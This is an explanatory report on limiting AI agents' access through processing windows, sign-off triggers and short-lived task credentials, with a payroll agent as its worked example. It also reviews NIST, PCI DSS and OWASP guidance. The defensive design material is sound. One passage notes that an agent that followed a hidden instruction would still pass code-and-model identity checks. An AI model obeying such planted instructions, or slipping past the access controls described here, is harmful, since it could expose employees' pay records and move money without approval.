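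Human approval helps only while approvers still read the requests. NIST compares consent fatigue to an attack in which a thief sends a user repeated login prompts until the user approves one to make them stop. An emergency procedure is vulnerable to the same attack. The company could allow only one open request per payroll run and block further requests for that run after an approver refuses one.

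The number of approval requests depends on what each approval covers. A manager can carefully read the regular payroll sign-off and an occasional emergency request, but not 100 renewals of an operation budget in every run. If a help-desk assistant handled 1,000 requests a day and each needed a 30-second approval, the approvals would take someone more than eight hours a day.

One remedy NIST mentions is the "flight plan", a list of intended actions that a person approves once, before the agent begins. For the Good Friday run, the plan could be to send the file with a given fingerprint to the bank before 2:30 p.m. and do nothing else. The issuer or the bank then has to enforce the plan, because if the agent can freely depart from it, the person has in effect approved any action.

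Requiring a second approver does little against fatigue. If each person assumes the other has read the request, two careless approvals may be no better than one. It makes sense to save human approval for access that is both rare and dangerous, and to let software decide the rest by fixed rules.

### Calendar, event or task

Three common triggers for opening access are a calendar, an approval such as the manager's sign-off of the pay run, and a single task. For a single task, the agent receives just-in-time access that ends when the task does.

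Sign-off cannot open the whole payroll run, because there is nothing to sign until the agent has calculated everyone's pay. It can open the payment step:

1. The calendar opens the calculating account at 9 a.m.
2. When the manager approves the payment file, the approval system signs a message containing the file's fingerprint and the number of the run.
3. The issuer checks the signature and makes sure that it has not already opened access for this run.
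4. The issuer gives the paying account a credential that works for that one file and expires within the hour.

Credentials can also be tied to a single task instead of a schedule. *Ephemeral Agent Credentialing* (Artis, 2026) describes a design in which every click, automatic message or scheduled trigger starts a new copy of the agent with its own identity. The copy's credential covers only its task and lasts five to ten minutes by default. Artis objects that ordinary tokens outlast the work. For example, a 15-minute token for a two-minute task stays valid for 13 minutes after the agent has finished, when only an attacker would use it. At 1,000 tasks a day, that adds up to about 217 hours of unnecessary access.

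The table compares the three for an attacker who already has the agent's long-term secret.

| Trigger | What the attacker must still obtain or forge | What happens if the trigger fails | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Nothing, if the attacker can wait; otherwise a false clock or an altered schedule | The run cannot start, or access opens when there is no work | The schedule and a log of openings, but no reason for any particular opening |
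| Approved event | The manager's approval, through a stolen login or a false file that passes review | Payment waits, or a repeated message opens access twice | Who approved which file, and when |
| Single task | A believable task, which may be as easy as sending a message | One task stops, or all of them if the issuer is down; a stuck task may keep its access | A link between each credential and its task |

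The calendar is the weakest of the three against a patient thief, but it doesn't depend on a message arriving on the day, and nobody can get the window opened early by persuasion. An event trigger is stronger because the thief has to deceive or impersonate a particular person. The strength of a task trigger depends on who can create a task. If any employee can create one by writing to the help desk, anyone who has stolen an employee's login can too.

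The choice of trigger also affects how well an action can be explained afterward. Surapani and colleagues say that people should be able to trace each consequential action to a person, confine it to what that person delegated, and contest it later, but they find that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three. With a calendar, Thursday's access can be traced only to whoever wrote the schedule in January, whereas with sign-off, the payment can be traced to the manager who saw the file that day.

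Whichever trigger opens the payment step, the system can run a further check there. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), guidance from an industry group, recommends tying an agent's identity to facts such as a signature on its current code and model, and verifying them at every critical operation. A thief using a stolen credential with different software would fail this check, but an agent that had followed a hidden instruction would pass because its code and model would be unchanged.

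The bank can also combine triggers. If it requires both an open window and a sign-off, a thief has to satisfy both, but a failure of either one can stop a legitimate run. If each fails independently on 1% of paydays, payroll would be stuck about once every two years, instead of once every four with a single trigger. If the bank accepts either trigger, payroll is harder to block, but a thief can choose the easier one. Emergency access is a second way in, so it should be at least as hard to obtain as regular access.

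### Whether repeated requests amount to standing access

Task credentials change very little if the agent can request a new one at any time and the issuer always agrees. The agent can then reach the same data at any hour, and so can a thief who has the secret the agent uses to request credentials. The short lifetimes would add log entries without removing any access.

This is correct if the issuer grants credentials on request alone, but the issuer can also require evidence that the agent cannot create. Suppose a help-desk assistant answers employees' questions about their pay at a company with 2,000 employees, and for each ticket it receives a ten-minute credential for one employee's record. If the issuer doesn't check that the ticket exists, a thief with the agent's secret can make 2,000 requests and read every record. If the issuer looks up the ticket in a system that the agent cannot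 write to, the thief can read only the records of employees with open tickets, perhaps 30 at any moment.

That system has to be hard to fool. If employees can open tickets only about their own pay, a thief has to steal another login for each additional record. If anyone can open a ticket about anyone else by email, the thief can send 2,000 emails and the objection applies again, although that many emails should be noticeable.

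Limits on renewal only partly address the objection. In Artis's design, the system logs every renewal, caps the number per task and does not widen the credential's permissions. These limits stop one task from lasting forever, but they don't stop the agent or a thief from starting another. Artis also proposes an extra check before critical operations such as financial transactions. This check is probably the most important part for payroll, but in April 2026 it was still on the roadmap for the software that implements the design.

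The permissions also have to be narrow. NHIMG, which publishes a journal on non-human identities, argues that short-lived credentials help agents only when the task is tightly defined. A ten-minute credential for the whole payroll database would still give a thief enough time to copy all 2,000 records.

The objection is easier to answer for payroll than for a help desk. The calendar allows one run every two weeks, the sign-off covers one file, and the agent controls neither. Any requests it makes on the other 13 days, however many, only trigger an alarm.

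### Which agents suit a fixed window

A window suits an agent whose work comes at predictable times and can wait until the window opens. These conditions don't determine how much the window protects the company.

| Agent | When the work comes | Suitable trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Every two weeks, on a known day | Calendar for the calculation, sign-off for the payment |
| Month-end accounts | Every month, but the work ends on a different day each time | Approved event, with a latest end date |
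| Nightly reconciliation | Every night, at a fixed hour | Calendar |
| Fraud monitoring | All the time | None; continuous read access, with a separate event for blocking payments |
| Help-desk assistant | Whenever somebody asks | Single task |

Month-end accounts are similar to payroll, but their end is less predictable because invoices arrive late and an accountant may reopen a balance that seemed final. A fixed window would have to cover the slowest month. If it ran from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on five consecutive days and revocation took 24 hours, a thief would have about an 18% chance of being able to use a leaked credential, twice the figure for payroll. It is better for the head of finance to open access when the work begins and close it when they lock the accounts. A latest end date closes access if they forget.

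Nightly reconciliation, which compares the company's records with the bank's, fits a schedule best but gains less from it. A one-hour window every night leaves a 23-hour gap, so if revocation takes 24 hours, a thief who keeps trying is certain to find the window open. The window still cuts the average time a stolen credential is usable to one twenty-fourth. The alarm matters more here, because if it leads to revocation within 21 minutes of a leak, the chance of a break-in falls from 100% to 5.6%. The agent should have read-only access in any case, since it only needs to report differences.

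A fixed window would harm fraud monitoring. An agent that worked from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays would miss 128 of the week's 168 hours, and thieves would soon learn when it was off. The company has to accept standing access and reduce the risk in other ways. The agent can use short-lived tokens that let it read transactions but not move money. Blocking a payment can require a separate credential, issued when there is a fraud alert, and a person can review each block soon afterward. A false alert could delay a legitimate payment, but a thief with the reading credential could not send money.

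A help-desk assistant has no schedule to follow. Limiting its access to office hours might suit the support staff, but it would leave every employee's record open for eight hours a day to serve questions that take two minutes each. Some of its work could still be done in a set window. If employees ask for copies of old payslips, for example, the assistant can collect the requests and fetch the files in one batch each evening.

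### What official guidance asks for

SP 800-53 comes closest to calling for a processing window. Its control on usage conditions, AC-2(11), directs an organisation to enforce conditions on the use of chosen accounts. NIST gives the example of limiting use to certain days of the week, times of day or durations, and says that monitoring can raise an alert when somebody breaks these limits. The catalogue doesn't mention AI agents here, but its access rules cover programs acting for users as well as the users themselves.

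STIG Viewer's *Usage Conditions*, a page that reproduces the control, lists it only in the high baseline, the set of controls for federal systems whose failure would do the most damage. Even for those systems, the organisation chooses which accounts and conditions the control covers, so an agency could meet the requirement by restricting where a request comes from, without setting a time limit. A private company, such as the one in the payroll example, does not have to follow the catalogue unless a contract requires it.

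Companies that handle card data must follow PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. WithPCI's *8.2.7 Accounts used by third parties*, an unofficial copy of part of the standard, gives the rule for outside parties that access a company's systems remotely. The company must enable their accounts only while needed, disable them when not in use, and monitor them for unexpected activity. On that wording, if a supplier's agent connects to a card system every night, its account should be disabled during the day.

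The rule for a company's own software is weaker. Requirement 7.2.5 (mandatory since 31 March 2025), as WithPCI reproduces it, limits application and system accounts to the least privilege they need and to the systems that need them, but sets no hours. A nightly job could therefore need a timed account if a supplier's agent ran it, but not if the company's own agent did. The difference may rest on an assumption that companies watch their own software more closely than a supplier's, which is less safe to assume when the software is an agent. Most payroll data falls outside PCI DSS because employees' bank account numbers are not card data.

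PCI DSS also covers emergencies. According to the auditing firm Schellman, stricter rules apply to a service account if a person can log in with it. Staff may use a shared account only in exceptional circumstances and only while those last. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Does PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 allow users to share authentication credentials?* explains that the purpose is to make every action attributable to an individual. If a clerk at a company bound by the standard logged in as the agent to finish a stuck run, the company would have to record which clerk it was.

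NIST's work on agents in 2026 consists so far of questions and advice. In its February concept paper, NIST asks whether access policies can change automatically when an agent's circumstances do, and notes that one existing standard supports event-triggered policy updates. The paper's proposed use cases are office work, security and software development. The August post says that just-in-time access is still not in general use. Neither document mentions recurring windows. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the agency's series on agent identity.

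The OpenID Foundation recommends task credentials, with tokens that issuers create when an agent's work starts and that expire within minutes. Its contributors have seen companies store four-month tokens for agents to use, which makes them effectively permanent keys. The payroll agent can follow this advice within its window, but a maximum token lifetime does not set a schedule for the agent's long-term secret. The foundation addressed these recommendations to NIST, so they are not binding. South (2025), lead editor of an earlier white paper for the foundation, also reported demand for clearer best practice on how agents prove their identity and obtain permission.

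OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has one list for AI agents and another for non-human identities. According to Artis, the risks on the second list include leaked secrets, excessive privileges and accounts that nobody shuts down. According to NHIMG, the list for agents suggests running checks while the agent is working. Neither list sets requirements, and a processing window is one possible response to the risks they describe.

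A NIST project to adapt SP 800-53 to AI may produce more specific rules. NIST published a concept paper for it in August 2025 and later an outline on predictive AI, with initial comments due by 13 February 2026. The planned adaptations also cover NIST's use cases for single agents and groups of agents. Under the existing AC-2(11), the project could specify when an agent's account should work and what should happen when payday moves.
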